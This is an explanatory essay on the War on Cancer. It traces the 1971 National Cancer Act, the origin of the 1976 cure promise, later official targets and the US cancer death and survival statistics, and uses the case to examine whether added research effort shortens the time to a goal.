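# The War on Cancer: why a large rise in research effort did not bring the promised cure on time

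## What was the War on Cancer, and what question about forecasting does it raise?

The War on Cancer is the common name for the expansion of American cancer research that began with the National Cancer Act, which President Richard Nixon signed on 23 December 1971. The Act enlarged the National Cancer Institute (NCI), founded in 1937 and the US government's main funder of cancer research. Congress more than tripled the NCI's yearly appropriation within six years, according to *Cancer Crusade* (Rettig, 1977), a history of the law. Some advocates had spoken of a cure by 1976, the bicentennial of American independence, but it did not come, and fifty years after that date cancer is still a leading cause of death.

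The War on Cancer interests forecasters because it is a well-documented case in which a government sharply increased research effort in pursuit of a stated goal. If research money buys progress, a large increase in funding should bring a goal nearer, and forecasters want to know by how much. Some forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, use this kind of reasoning. They base their predictions on the amount of research effort instead of the number of years that pass.

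Sources disagree about where the name came from. The National Cancer Institute's *National Cancer Act of 1971* credits Nixon with the phrase "war on cancer", while the Nixon Library's *War on Cancer* (2023), a guide to the presidential papers, reports that neither the law nor the administration ever used it. In his main statements of 1971, Nixon spoke of a campaign, an attack, an assault and a crusade, which fits the library's account. The philanthropist Mary Lasker had been calling for a "War on Cancer" since the late 1960s, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars*.

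### What cancer is, and how doctors treated it in 1971

The National Cancer Institute's *What Is Cancer?* defines cancer as a disease in which cells divide uncontrollably and spread into surrounding tissue. A benign tumor is an abnormal growth that stays where it began, whereas a malignant tumor invades nearby tissue and can spread through the blood or lymphatic system to form secondary tumors, called metastases, in distant parts of the body. Cancer is most lethal once it has spread this way.

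The word "cancer" covers many diseases. CDC's *What is cancer*, a page from the US public health agency, puts the number of types at more than 100, and Rettig arrived at nearly the same figure in the 1970s by sorting cancers by organ and by cell. Carcinomas, which arise in the sheets of cells that cover the body's surfaces and line its glands, made up almost 90 percent of human cases. Sarcomas arise in supporting tissue such as fibers and blood vessels, while leukemias and lymphomas arise in the blood-forming cells of the marrow and lymph nodes. The phrase "a cure for cancer" was therefore ambiguous from the start, since it could mean either a single remedy for all these diseases or a separate remedy for each.

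Doctors had three treatments in 1971, and the choice among them depended mostly on whether the cancer had spread. They used surgery for solid tumors that were still near where they began, often together with radiotherapy. They also used radiotherapy for tumors that a surgeon could not reach. Treatment worked best when doctors caught the disease early. About 85 percent of women with breast cancer lived at least five years if the tumor was still localized, compared with 53 percent if it had spread to the surrounding region. For lung cancer, which is hard to detect early, the figures were 29 and 9 percent. Surgery seemed to be near its limit, since more extensive operations had not raised the cure rate.

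Chemotherapy, the use of drugs that kill cancer cells, was the newest of the three. It was the treatment of choice for leukemias and lymphomas, which have usually spread through the body by the time of diagnosis. Its best-known success was against acute leukemia in children. Before the drugs, half of these children died within four months; by the early 1970s, median survival in many clinics had reached three years, and some children had lived more than five years with no sign of disease. Doctors could do much less against most solid tumors that had already spread, and used radiation and drugs mainly to relieve symptoms.

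In 1930, fewer than one in five cancer patients lived five years after treatment. By the late 1950s, one in three did. Earlier diagnosis can raise this figure even if patients live no longer, because the five years are counted from an earlier date. People also knew enough by then to prevent some cancers, especially lung cancer, whose main cause was cigarette smoking. Even so, cancer caused about one in six American deaths, and the American Cancer Society, a large charity, expected 650,000 new cases in 1972. The public feared cancer more than heart disease, even though heart disease killed more people.

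### How the Act came about

Rettig traces the push for a new law to Lasker and a circle of friends in business, medicine and advertising, rather than to the White House or the scientists. The group had spent two decades persuading Congress to pay for medical research, but growth in that funding slowed after 1967. Lasker also suspected that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal research organization to which the NCI belonged, put biology in general ahead of beating particular diseases. She wanted more money for cancer research and wanted it taken out of the NIH's control.

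Lasker worked through the Senate. In April 1970, at the urging of Senator Ralph Yarborough of Texas, the Senate set up a Panel of Consultants on the Conquest of Cancer, half of them doctors and scientists and half laypeople. Lasker had a large say in choosing them, and made sure that they included Republican businessmen who could disarm opposition from the Nixon administration. One of these businessmen, the investor Benno Schmidt, became chairman. In its report of 4 December 1970, the panel asked for a new agency independent of the NIH, a comprehensive national plan, and a budget that would rise to between $800 million and $1 billion a year by 1976. The consultants debated the agency at length but barely discussed the budget, which Rettig describes as a matter of picking suitable round numbers.

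In his *State of the Union Address* (1971) on 22 January, Nixon asked for an extra $100 million to look for a cure. He said the time had come for the kind of concentrated effort "that split the atom and took man to the moon". Three days later, Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits introduced a bill to create the separate agency.

Most of the year's debate was about that agency. Its supporters argued that cancer would never get priority inside the NIH, whose leaders had to divide money across all of medicine, and they pointed to the space program as proof of what an independent agency could do. Robert Marston, the NIH director, answered that cancer research depended on the work of virologists, immunologists and cell biologists throughout the NIH, whether or not that work was labeled cancer research. He argued that separating the NCI would harm both the NCI and the rest of the NIH. Most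 biomedical scientists agreed with him.

Nixon wanted a compromise. His *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program* (11 May 1971) proposed a "cancer cure program" inside the NIH, with its own budget and a director answerable to the president. In July the Senate voted 79 to 1 for a bill much closer to Kennedy's idea of an agency modeled on NASA. The House of Representatives held four weeks of hearings, sided with the scientists, and in November voted 350 to 5 to keep cancer research in the NIH. The House won on the main point in the negotiations between the two chambers, and the NCI remained part of the NIH. The Senate passed the final bill 85 to 0, and Nixon signed it on 23 December.

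### What the law changed

*The National Cancer Act of 1971* (U.S. Congress, 1971) is mostly about who reports to whom. It gave the NCI's director the right to send a yearly budget estimate straight to the president. The head of the NIH and the cabinet secretary above him could comment on the estimate but not change it. The president would now appoint the NCI's director, who still answered to the NIH on everything except the budget.

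A three-member President's Cancer Panel would monitor the whole program. The law required it to meet at least twelve times a year and to tell the president at once of any "delays or blockages", but it had no power to run the program. Paradis, Chao and colleagues (2023) note in *The US President's Cancer Panel* that the panel is still purely advisory and that, to their knowledge, no other NIH advisory committee reports directly to the president. Its early influence went well beyond its formal role because Nixon made Schmidt its first chairman. Schmidt had led the campaign for the law, and Rettig judged him the most powerful figure in the program through 1976.

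A National Cancer Advisory Board replaced the old advisory council. It had 23 members, 18 of them appointed by the president, and could hold hearings and investigate any part of the program. The Act also authorized fifteen new centers for clinical research, training and the demonstration of advanced treatment. It revived a program to bring existing methods of diagnosis and treatment to state and local health agencies, and it ordered the creation of an international data bank of research results.

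Finally, the director had to submit an annual report and a plan for the next five years. To prepare the NCI's plan, about 250 scientists in forty panels spent four months drafting statements of what research to do, and the result filled seven volumes. Rettig found that the plan helped explain the program to Congress and the public but had little effect on its daily management.

Congress authorized up to $1.59 billion over three years for all this, but later appropriated less. The law neither promised a cure nor set a date for one. According to its findings, new scientific leads, if energetically pursued, "may significantly advance the time" when better prevention and treatment become available. The findings linked greater effort to earlier progress but did not estimate how much earlier it would come.

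### If effort doubles, does the wait halve?

A crash program is a project that receives a sudden, large increase in money and people in order to reach a stated goal sooner. In 1971 the models were the wartime project to build the atom bomb and the moon landing. By this definition, which does not require central management, the War on Cancer was a crash program, though a loosely managed one. The label is open to some dispute. Rettig thought the consultants had proposed "something substantially less than a crash program", because they never settled who would direct the research. Their staff wanted central management in the style of the bomb project, the scientists on the panel defended the freedom of individual researchers, and the report accommodated both.

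Research effort means the inputs to research. One can measure it in money after inflation, years of researchers' work, counts of publications or clinical trials, or, for AI, computing power. None of these measures results. They can also grow at different rates. For example, a budget can double while the number of scientists grows much less, because prices and salaries rise too. Cumulative effort is the total effort devoted to a goal up to a given date.

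In an effort-indexed forecast, the chance of success depends on how much research effort people add, not on how many years pass. A calendar-time forecast might assign a goal the same chance of success each year, whatever the budget. An effort-indexed forecast would assign it the same chance for each additional billion dollars or thousand researcher-years. The two forecasts agree as long as annual effort stays constant, but differ when it jumps, as it did after 1971.

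The War on Cancer raises the question of whether doubling the research effort should be expected to achieve a goal in about half the time. If the goal would take twenty more years at the present rate of work, doubling that rate today would fit the same amount of work into ten. This assumes that the second billion dollars buys as much progress as the first, and that no part of the work takes a fixed time regardless of the budget.

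People raised such doubts before the law passed. Marston warned in December 1970 that doubling spending in a single year would probably overload both the laboratories and the supply of experts, and so achieve less than the sponsors hoped. Nixon said in May 1971 that "more money alone will not be enough". Rettig gave the economist's version of the argument, that money can speed up science by letting established researchers work on a larger scale and by drawing in new ones, but at some point the next recruit is less capable than the last. They doubted that results would grow in proportion to spending, though none of them denied that more money would help. Nobody in 1971 seems to have estimated how much it would help.

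Three different claims tend to run together when people call the War on Cancer a failure.

The claim that the program missed its goal depends on what the goal was and who set it. The Act named no date, and Nixon conceded at the signing, in his *Statement About the National Cancer Act of 1971* (1971), that nobody could predict the rate of progress with confidence. The claim that progress was slow is about how much changed per year, so it needs a measure, such as deaths or survival. The claim that the extra effort saved no time compares what happened with what would have happened on the old budget, which nobody can observe.

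Any of these can be true without the others. If a treatment that would have arrived in 2010 without the Act had arrived in 1995 instead, the program would have missed a 1976 deadline by nineteen years, and patients waiting through the 1980s would reasonably have called progress slow, yet the added effort would have saved fifteen years. If deaths had fallen quickly because people stopped smoking for reasons unrelated to the NCI, progress would have been fast, but the research money might have saved no time.

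The third claim matters most for an effort-indexed forecast. A missed deadline may show only that somebody underestimated the task, and slow progress only that the task was large. But if a great deal of added effort brought the goal no closer, counting effort was the wrong way to forecast it.

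## Who promised a cure, and by what date?

The 1976 deadline seems to have begun as a question in a newspaper advertisement. Nine months later, both houses of Congress had unanimously adopted it. In Rettig's history, a lobbyist and two politicians linked a cure to 1976, while the scientists around them called a cure close or certain without mentioning that year.

### Where the year 1976 came from

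By 1969 Mary Lasker's most powerful allies in Congress had died or retired, and she needed a new way to raise money for cancer research. She found one in *Cure for Cancer: A National Goal*, a 1968 book by the physician Solomon Garb, who wanted the government to adopt a cure as a goal, as it had adopted space flight. Lasker, Garb and several friends formed a Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer, which shared an address with her own foundation. On 9 December 1969 the committee ran a full-page advertisement in the New York Times and the Washington Post, headlined "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer".

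Luke Quinn, a retired Air Force colonel who lobbied for Lasker and the American Cancer Society, wrote the text. He assured Nixon that the country's top cancer researchers had no doubt that "the final answer to cancer" could be found. Then he asked, "Why don't we try to conquer cancer by America's 200th birthday?" He presented a cure as certainly possible but proposed the date only as a goal.

Quinn soon took the date, previously posed as a question, to Congress. At his request, Representative John Rooney of New York introduced a resolution on 4 March 1970 that called the conquest of cancer a national crusade "to be accomplished by 1976". The House passed a slightly amended version on 15 July, and the Senate followed on 28 August. Such a resolution records the opinion of Congress but does not spend money or bind anyone, which may be why it passed so easily. Rettig notes that nobody in Congress,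 the NCI, the American Cancer Society, the Panel of Consultants or the wider scientific community publicly called the language preposterous.

Senator Ralph Yarborough also named 1976 when he proposed the Panel of Consultants in March 1970. He told the Senate that the panel would recommend what was needed to achieve cures for the major forms of cancer by then. At the panel's first meeting, in June, he was less definite, saying that conquering cancer by that year would be a fitting tribute to the bicentennial.

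Yarborough also recalled experts testifying, years earlier, that $1 billion a year would bring an understanding of the cause and cure of cancer within a decade. This was the campaign's closest thing to a forecast tied to effort, since it specified spending as well as time, but it does not fit the 1976 date. The NCI's appropriation in 1970 was $190 million. The panel went on to ask for $400 million in fiscal 1972, with increases of $100 million to $150 million in each later year, for a total of $3 billion to $3.5 billion by the end of fiscal 1976. Even if Congress had granted every dollar, the country would have spent about a third of the $10 billion implied by the experts' forecast, though nobody seems to have done this sum at the time.

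### What Farber, Endicott and the panel said

In the advertisement, Quinn quoted Sidney Farber, the Boston physician who in 1948 had reported the first drug-induced remissions in children with acute leukemia, as saying, "We are so close to a cure for cancer." Farber thought the only things missing were will, money and the kind of planning that had put a man on the moon.

He had been making a version of this argument for almost twenty years. In 1952 he complained that laboratory research had run far ahead of its use in patients. In 1964 he sat on a presidential commission on heart disease, cancer and stroke, most of whose members came from Lasker's circle. The commission concluded that the nation could sharply reduce the toll of all three diseases at once and lacked only the will to do so.

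Farber was more careful before a Senate subcommittee in March 1971. He had "no question" that conquering cancer was a realistic goal, but he said that cancer was not a single disease and would probably not yield to a single treatment. He expected the different cancers to yield one by one, with "vast inroads" in "a relatively short period of time". The one number he gave was for the cure rate, which he said doctors could raise from a third of patients to a half if every patient received the early diagnosis and treatment that the best centers already offered. This was his most testable claim because it needed no new discovery, though he put no date on it either. Farber had been saying for two decades that success would come soon, a forecast that is hard to prove wrong, so his confidence is poor evidence about timing.

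Kenneth Endicott ran the NCI's chemotherapy program from 1955 and later became the institute's director. The National Library of Medicine quotes him, without giving a date, as predicting that "the next step--the complete cure--is almost sure to follow." He was more cautious as an administrator, writing in December 1957 that the program should level off for the time being so that its staff and contractors could sort out their problems. Within months, Congress had raised the program's budget by almost half.

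Endicott's next step came for some cancers. *Mission Possible?*, a retrospective from the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer center in New York, lists leukemia, lymphoma and testicular cancer among those doctors can now cure even after they have spread. The step mostly did not come for the common solid tumors, a pattern Rettig could already see in the program's results in the 1970s.

The Panel of Consultants named no year for a cure. In its December 1970 report, it asked for a law committing the government to conquering cancer "at the earliest possible time". The report gave 1976 as the year the budget would reach its full size, and a reader who already knew Rooney's resolution could easily have confused that date with the resolution's deadline for a cure. Benno Schmidt, the panel's chairman, read the senators a closing paragraph that called cancer "an implacable foe" and warned against underestimating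 the difficulty. When he cited the resolution to them the following March, he mentioned the national crusade but, in Rettig's account, not the deadline.

In a 1995 recollection that Memorial Sloan Kettering quotes, Schmidt said that a cure for cancer, as for other poorly understood diseases, had to wait for basic research into what the disease was. He said this long after 1976, so it deserves somewhat less weight. The panel's text partly supports him, since it asked for ample basic research and generous grants to independent scientists. Still, he had spent 1970 and 1971 alongside people who were promising much more, and their promises were useful to him.

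The National Cancer Act set no date for a cure. The most sober forecast of the year came from Surgeon General Jesse Steinfeld, one of those resisting the panel's plan for a separate agency. He told the Senate subcommittee that Americans should prepare for "a waiting period of unknown and possibly anguishing duration". His forecast has held up better than anything else witnesses said about timing at those hearings.

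Later accounts tend to report the promise of a cure by 1976 without saying who made it. The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective* attributes it to the Act's most optimistic boosters, and KFF Health News' *The War on Cancer at 50* reports that many people expected a cure within five years. Both are probably right about the mood, but the promise was never the official aim of the program that Congress funded. A forecaster who counts the War on Cancer as a failed five-year plan is judging that program by Rooney's resolution.

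### Why the advocates were confident

Childhood leukemia was the main medical reason to expect a cure. In April 1953 Farber showed a Senate subcommittee a slide of a small boy in excellent condition 45 months after starting treatment. Farber said the boy was "leading the way" and that people in the field believed they could achieve the same result in other children. The senators were impressed, and for fiscal 1955 the NCI had $3 million for chemotherapy. By the 1960s, planes were bringing children to the NCI's hospital in Bethesda every Sunday night for their monthly drugs. Robert Mayer, who worked there as a young doctor, told KFF Health News that some colleagues thought the staff a little crazy for giving people "cell poisons", but then stories of surviving children began to spread.

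Such stories showed that drugs could control a cancer that had spread throughout the body, which many doctors had doubted. But nobody could tell from them how long it would take to achieve the same result with lung or colon cancer.

The panel's scientists wrote that cancer chemotherapy was at the stage the chemotherapy of infectious disease had reached in 1937. Doctors were using penicillin with great success by the end of the Second World War, at most eight years later. Anyone who took the parallel literally would have expected a comparable cancer drug before 1980, though the panel did not draw that conclusion.

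The Moon landing, five months before the advertisement, also raised confidence. Garb concluded from the space program that money could buy scientific talent and that a clear goal helped. Yarborough had the atom bomb in mind as well as the Moon landing. Senator Jacob Javits told the administration's witnesses in March 1971 that Americans felt about cancer as they had felt about the moon shot, and that they believed the suffering was unnecessary. Critics attacked the comparison from the start.

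Hardly anyone, though, attacked the claim that cancer research was ripe for a large expansion. The panel based that claim on a scientific report listing 103 areas of promise, including 23 in immunology and 16 in the study of cancer viruses. But the panel had agreed on its main recommendations by early October 1970, before its scientists finished the report in November. "We mashed it together, we got it together in a hurry," said Joseph Burchenal, who edited it. He thought it solid but not brilliant. Rettig found that the report contained many admissions of missing knowledge and inadequate methods, and that it described past progress as coming in small steps.

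Neither Congress nor the scientific community examined the panel's report closely. Many medical scientists privately believed that no major advance was near, but they kept silent, which Rettig reads as a concession to political reality. In public, even the opponents of a separate cancer agency agreed with the panel's assessment of scientific opportunity. Robert Marston, the NIH director, endorsed it in a memorandum four days after the panel reported, and Steinfeld told the senators that the past decade's discoveries had opened "new and promising vistas".

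Experts also had a financial reason to keep quiet. Medical research budgets had been tight since 1967, and this was a chance to get more money. Opponents could fight over who would control it without questioning whether the science justified it. The apparent agreement of experts in 1971 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. They had agreed that cancer research deserved more support, but nobody had pressed them on how soon it would succeed.

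### What the NCI could report by 1975

In January 1975, eighteen months before the bicentennial, NCI director Frank Rauscher published a progress report titled *Cancer Program is well underway*. He wrote of the "ultimate conquest" of cancer and described the immediate work as developing and applying ways to reduce new cases, illness and deaths.

He gave most space to breast cancer and conceded that its death rate had barely changed in 35 years. The most striking result he reported came from a clinical trial of an oral drug, L-PAM, in women whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes under the arm. After two years, the cancer had come back in 1 of 30 premenopausal women who took the drug after surgery, compared with 11 of 37 who took a placebo. The difference was smaller in older women. He also reported three-year survival of 60 percent in Wilms' tumor, a childhood kidney cancer, and complete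 responses to drug combinations in 45 percent of 80 patients with advanced non-Hodgkin's lymphoma.

These were real advances in treatment, though the L-PAM comparison rested on 67 women and a dozen relapses, and they were far from a cure for the major cancers. Otis Brawley, an oncologist and epidemiologist who annotated the report for The Cancer Letter, points out that Rauscher often measured progress by earlier detection or five-year survival instead of deaths. Both measures can improve while just as many people die. Rauscher did cite one result based on deaths. In a study of 31,000 women screened by examination and X-ray, breast cancer deaths fell by a third over five years.

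The NCI and the American Cancer Society were by then offering screening to as many as 270,000 women a year. Brawley thinks they put science into practice too fast, because few radiologists or pathologists had the training to read the results. Two years after Rauscher's report, a pathologist reviewed 506 of the smallest growths the program had found and judged that 66 were not cancer. Almost all of those 66 women had already been treated, usually by removal of the breast and the chest muscles beneath it. Pressure for early results does not fully explain the episode, but this is one of the few cases in the record where haste did identifiable harm.

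The cancer death rate was still rising when the bicentennial passed. Critics began calling the program a "medical Vietnam", according to the historian Robin Wolfe Scheffler. The National Library of Medicine concludes that Lasker weakened her political influence by suggesting that the country could conquer cancer within years.

### The targets that came later

Officials kept setting dates. The table lists the main ones and, where the goal was specific enough to calculate it, how much the age-adjusted death rate would have had to fall each year to meet the goal.

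| Who set it, and when | Goal | Deadline | Yearly fall needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, 1970 | "Conquest" of cancer | 1976 | Undefined | Missed |
| NCI, 1986 | Cut the death rate by up to half | 2000 | About 4.5% from 1985 | Missed; the rate rose until 1991 and by 2000 was only a few percent below its 1985 level |
| American Cancer Society, 1996 | Halve the death rate from its 1990 level | 2015 | About 2.7% from 1990 | Missed; the rate fell 26% |
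| NCI director, 2003 | End suffering and death from cancer | 2015 | All deaths, in 12 years | Missed; about 600,000 Americans still die of cancer each year |
| Cancer Moonshot, 2016 | A decade's progress in five years | About 2021 | Undefined | Impossible to score; its special funding ended in 2023 |
| Renewed Moonshot, 2022 | Cut the death rate by at least half in 25 years | 2047 | About 2.7% | Open; its White House office closed when President Biden left in January 2025 |

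The targets became easier to check, because three of the five set after 1976 were for a specific fall in the death rate, but they did not become steadily more modest.

The first of these targets, for 2000, depended less on discoveries than on people changing their habits. The NCI's planners expected much of the fall to come from less smoking, better diets and safer workplaces. Kaluzny and O'Brien (2020), in *How vision and leadership shaped the U.S. National Cancer Institute's 50-year journey*, judge that the effort to carry out the plan was too small to have a major effect on smoking rates. The missed deadline is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to get a known remedy into use, and of planners assuming that others would act on their plan, than of how fast research moves. Even with a successful campaign, the date would have been hard to meet, because lung cancer takes years to appear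 and deaths fall slowly after people stop smoking.

The American Cancer Society allowed more time. It called its target a challenge goal, meant more to motivate than to predict, but the target had a baseline, a measure and a date. The 26 percent fall works out at about 1.2 percent a year, a little under half the pace required. This is the most informative of the missed targets because it shows by how much the society missed.

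Then in 2003 the NCI's director, Andrew von Eschenbach, proposed to eliminate cancer deaths by 2015, the same date by which the American Cancer Society, which had set its goal seven years earlier, hoped to halve them. He explained that he did not mean curing every cancer, and that many would become chronic diseases that people could live with. Kaluzny and O'Brien describe his plan as speeding up the cycle from discovery through development to delivery, with help from genomics and nanotechnology. He left the NCI for the Food and Drug Administration within three years.

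Of the later targets, the 2016 Moonshot bears most directly on whether more effort speeds progress. President Obama put Vice President Joe Biden in charge of it, and Biden said he aimed to double the rate of progress. Congress approved $1.8 billion over seven years, which added roughly 5 percent to the NCI's annual budget. Biden expected much of the gain to come from sharing data and getting institutions to cooperate, so the money doesn't fully measure the extra effort. But nobody defined a year's worth of progress, so there is no way to tell whether the country made ten years' worth in five.

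When Biden renewed the Cancer Moonshot as president in 2022, he set a goal of halving the cancer death rate over 25 years. The deadline is 2047, 22 years after he left office. The American Cancer Society had set almost the same goal for 1990 to 2015, and the country missed it. The death rate fell by about a third in the three decades after its 1991 peak, or roughly 1.4 percent a year, so the new goal requires a decline about twice as fast. That is more plausible than it sounds, because the decline had been speeding up by 2022.

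## How far has the United States come towards curing cancer?

The American cancer death rate was about 29 percent lower in 2023 than in 1971, when Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, and all of that net decline has come since 1999. Whether this counts as success depends on whether the goal was a remedy for every kind of cancer, a cure for half of all patients, as Farber hoped, or fewer deaths. Deaths could fall without any new drugs if enough people quit smoking, and a cure for a rare cancer might not noticeably change the national death rate.

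### Why five-year survival misleads

Doctors can seldom prove that they have cured a patient, because a few remaining cancer cells may take years to grow back. Statisticians therefore count how many patients are alive after a fixed period, usually five years. Relative survival, the standard measure, compares patients with similar people in the general population to account for deaths from other causes. *Cancer statistics, 2026*, the American Cancer Society's yearly compilation (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026), puts five-year relative survival at 70 percent for people diagnosed from 2015 to 2021, up from 49 percent in the mid-1970s. Rebecca Siegel, the lead author, called the rise a "stunning victory" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but she and her colleagues write in the paper that death rates are a better guide to progress.

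Five-year survival can rise even if nobody lives longer. One reason is lead time, which is how much earlier a test finds a cancer than symptoms would. Suppose 100 people each have a tumor that will kill them at 70. If doctors find the tumors when symptoms appear at 67, nobody lives five years after diagnosis, and five-year survival is 0 percent. If a screening test finds the same tumors at 64, five-year survival is 100 percent, even though everyone still dies at 70.

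Overdiagnosis, which is finding tumors that would never have caused harm, also raises the five-year survival rate. If 40 of 100 patients are alive five years after diagnosis, the rate is 40 percent. If a new scan finds harmless tumors in another 100 people, and all of them are alive five years later, the rate rises to 70 percent (140 of 200), although the same 60 people have died.

By the mid-1990s, five-year survival for prostate cancer had risen sharply, but the death rate had barely started to fall. In the early 1990s, doctors began testing large numbers of healthy men for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood that can indicate a tumor. Five-year survival rose from 68 percent for men diagnosed in 1975–77 to 97 percent for those diagnosed in 1995–97. The death rate did not peak until 1993.

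Survival rates can also understate progress. In the mid-1990s, 91 percent of melanoma patients already lived at least five years after diagnosis, mostly because doctors had caught the disease early. That figure has since risen only to 95 percent, even though new drugs greatly improved the treatment of melanoma that had spread. The melanoma death rate, which had been flat for about 25 years, fell by nearly 6 percent a year from 2013 to 2017.

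Comparing patients whose cancer had spread equally far removes part of the distortion. For cancers that had reached distant parts of the body, five-year survival rose from 17 percent in the mid-1990s to 35 percent. This rise is harder to attribute to the distortion, although better scans can change which stage patients are assigned to, and so change the average survival for each stage.

### What happened to the death rate

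The age-adjusted death rate is the number of deaths per 100,000 people, recalculated as if the population always had the same mix of ages. Without this adjustment, the death rate in an aging country could rise even while it fell in every age group. In 2023, for example, 4,981 more Americans died of cancer than in 2022, but the age-adjusted rate fell by 1.5 percent. The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* and the National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Statistics* both describe death rates as the best measure of progress against cancer.

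The age-adjusted death rate depends on how many people get cancer as well as on how many of them die from it, so on its own it cannot separate the effects of prevention from those of treatment. It also depends on which year's age mix is used as the standard. Rates are 15 to 50 percent higher on the 2000 standard, now in general use, than on the 1970 one (Jemal, Ward and Thun, 2010, *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer*), so figures from papers published decades apart are often not comparable.

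The US cancer death rate, age-adjusted to the 2000 standard population, was about 200 per 100,000 people in 1971. That figure is derived from The ASCO Post's *Research Letter Examines Changes in Cancer Mortality 50 Years After Passage*, which put the 2019 rate 27 percent below its 1971 level and 32 percent below its peak. The rate kept rising after the National Cancer Act. It had reached 207 by 1980, according to the National Cancer Institute's *SEER Cancer Statistics Review 1975-2016*, and peaked at about 215 in 1991. Issues in Science and Technology's *Treating Cancer as a Public Health Problem* gives 202.8 for 1999, roughly the same as in 1971. The rate fell by 1.0 percent a year in the 1990s and by 1.5 percent a year from 2001, reaching 141.4 in 2023, 34 percent below the peak.

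Siegel and her colleagues estimate that the fall in the cancer death rate since 1991 has averted 4.8 million deaths. They assume that the rate would otherwise have stayed at its peak, which was unusually high because of an epidemic of smoking. If they had used the 1971 rate instead, the estimate would be much smaller.

The cancer death rate has fallen most among the young. Between 1950 and 2016, it fell by 80 percent among children under five and by 46 percent among people aged 45 to 54, but by only 8 percent among those aged 75 to 84. Above age 85, it rose by 12 percent. Progress also varied by region. In 845 of 2,930 counties, mostly in the South, the rate was higher in 2019 than in 1971, though in all but 41 of them the rise was small enough to be due to chance.

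### From childhood leukemia to pancreatic cancer

The national average conceals enormous differences between cancers. The table uses the National Cancer Institute's longest comparable series, which covers white Americans.

| Cancer | Five-year survival, 1950–54 | Five-year survival, 2009–15 | Change in death rate, 1950–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodgkin lymphoma | 30% | 90% | −85% |
| Childhood cancers | 20% | 85% | −74% |
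| Testis | 57% | 97% | −69% |
| Colon and rectum | 37% | 68% | −59% |
| Breast (women) | 60% | 92% | −40% |
| Kidney | 34% | 75% | +23% |
| Pancreas | 1% | 8% | +29% |
| Brain and nervous system | 21% | 34% | +59% |
| Melanoma | 49% | 93% | +124% |
| Lung | 6% | 19% | +159% |

Survival rose for all ten cancers, including the five whose death rates also rose. More people were getting lung cancer because of cigarettes and melanoma because of sunlight. Scans done for other reasons have found many small kidney tumors, which raises the survival rate for kidney cancer whether or not finding them helps patients.

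The top of the table shows the cures that the advocates of 1971 had hoped for. Half of the children diagnosed with leukemia in the mid-1970s lived at least five years, compared with 89 percent of those diagnosed from 2015 to 2021. Among adolescents, the figure rose from 24 to 78 percent. Siegel and her colleagues attribute much of this improvement to doctors' better use of established chemotherapy. Over roughly the same period, survival rose from 72 to 89 percent in Hodgkin lymphoma and from 83 to 95 percent in testicular cancer. Jemal and colleagues attribute the fall in deaths from leukemia and Hodgkin lymphoma partly to treatments introduced between 1950 and 1970, so progress against those two diseases after the Act built on work that began before it.

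Childhood leukemia, Hodgkin lymphoma and testicular cancer are also uncommon, together making up about 1 percent of the 2.1 million cancer cases that the American Cancer Society expects in 2026. Pancreatic cancer will kill an estimated 52,740 people that year, more than breast cancer will. Its five-year survival rate has risen from 3 percent in the mid-1970s to 13 percent, partly because scans pick up a slower-growing type with a survival rate of 72 percent. The rate for the common type is 8 percent. The death rate from pancreatic cancer was 3 percent higher in 2019 than in 1971.

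Progress against brain cancer has hardly been better. Five-year survival was 32 percent in the mid-1990s and 33 percent for the most recent patients, and the death rate in 2019 was 8 percent above its 1971 level. These figures combine very different kinds of tumor. Well under one in ten patients with glioblastoma, the most common malignant brain tumor in adults, live five years.

Some cancers fall between these extremes, and doctors can now control them but usually can't cure them. Chronic myeloid leukemia, a slow-growing blood cancer, had a five-year survival of 22 percent in the mid-1970s. Drugs that block the enzyme driving it have raised that to 70 percent, and most patients can expect a nearly normal lifespan. This is close to what Andrew von Eschenbach meant in 2003 when he spoke of turning cancers into chronic diseases. Five-year survival for lung cancer that has spread to distant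 organs rose fivefold between the mid-1990s and 2015–21, but only from 2 to 10 percent.

### The dispute over treatment

The best-known attack on the record came from John Bailar, a biostatistician who had spent much of his career at the NCI. In *Progress against Cancer?* (1986), he and Elaine Smith examined the years from 1950 to 1982 and found that the age-adjusted death rate for all cancers combined, which they considered the best single measure of progress, had risen. They concluded that some 35 years of effort, aimed mostly at better treatment, had been a "qualified failure", and argued for putting more research into prevention.

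Bailar returned to the question with Heather Gornik in *Cancer Undefeated* (1997). On the age standard they used, the cancer death rate rose 6 percent between 1970 and 1994, from 189.6 to 200.9 per 100,000 people, although it fell 1 percent after 1991. They attributed the recent improvements mainly to fewer people getting certain cancers and to earlier detection, and called the effect of new treatments largely disappointing.

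Jemal and colleagues gave the usual reply, that critics who judged the program by the overall death rate had failed to allow for tobacco. Smoking had spread among men and then women earlier in the century, and the resulting lung cancers appeared decades later, just as the War on Cancer got under way. All three worked for the American Cancer Society, which had backed the 1971 campaign, but they used public death records that anyone can check.

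The National Cancer Institute's figures largely support them on this point. Lung cancer deaths rose from 14.9 per 100,000 in 1950 to 52.7 in 1983. The death rate from all other cancers was 180.5 in 1950, 156.5 in 1983 and 117.3 in 2016. It had already fallen by 13 percent when Bailar and Smith wrote, and it fell by another 25 percent by 2016. Excluding lung cancer does not remove the whole effect of tobacco, because smoking also helps cause other cancers, such as those of the bladder and mouth.

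But a falling death rate from cancers other than lung cancer does not show that treatment was working. Among white Americans, two of the three steepest declines since 1950 were in stomach and cervical cancer, and both owed little to better treatment of people who already had the disease. Jemal and colleagues attribute the decline in stomach cancer to refrigeration, which replaced salted and smoked food with fresh, and to fewer infections with a stomach bacterium. They attribute the decline in cervical cancer mostly to the Pap smear, a test that finds abnormal cells so that doctors can remove them before they turn into cancer.

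The reply therefore answers the charge that the country had made no progress, but it does not rebut much of Bailar's complaint about treatment. Setting lung cancer aside is also odd, because it kills more Americans than any other cancer, and for most of the period doctors could do little for patients who had it. Even scientists sympathetic to the program, such as Havas, Yin and Adams (2022) in *The role of aging in cancer*, did not consider the 27 percent fall from 1971 to 2019 an unqualified success.

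### Where the averted deaths came from

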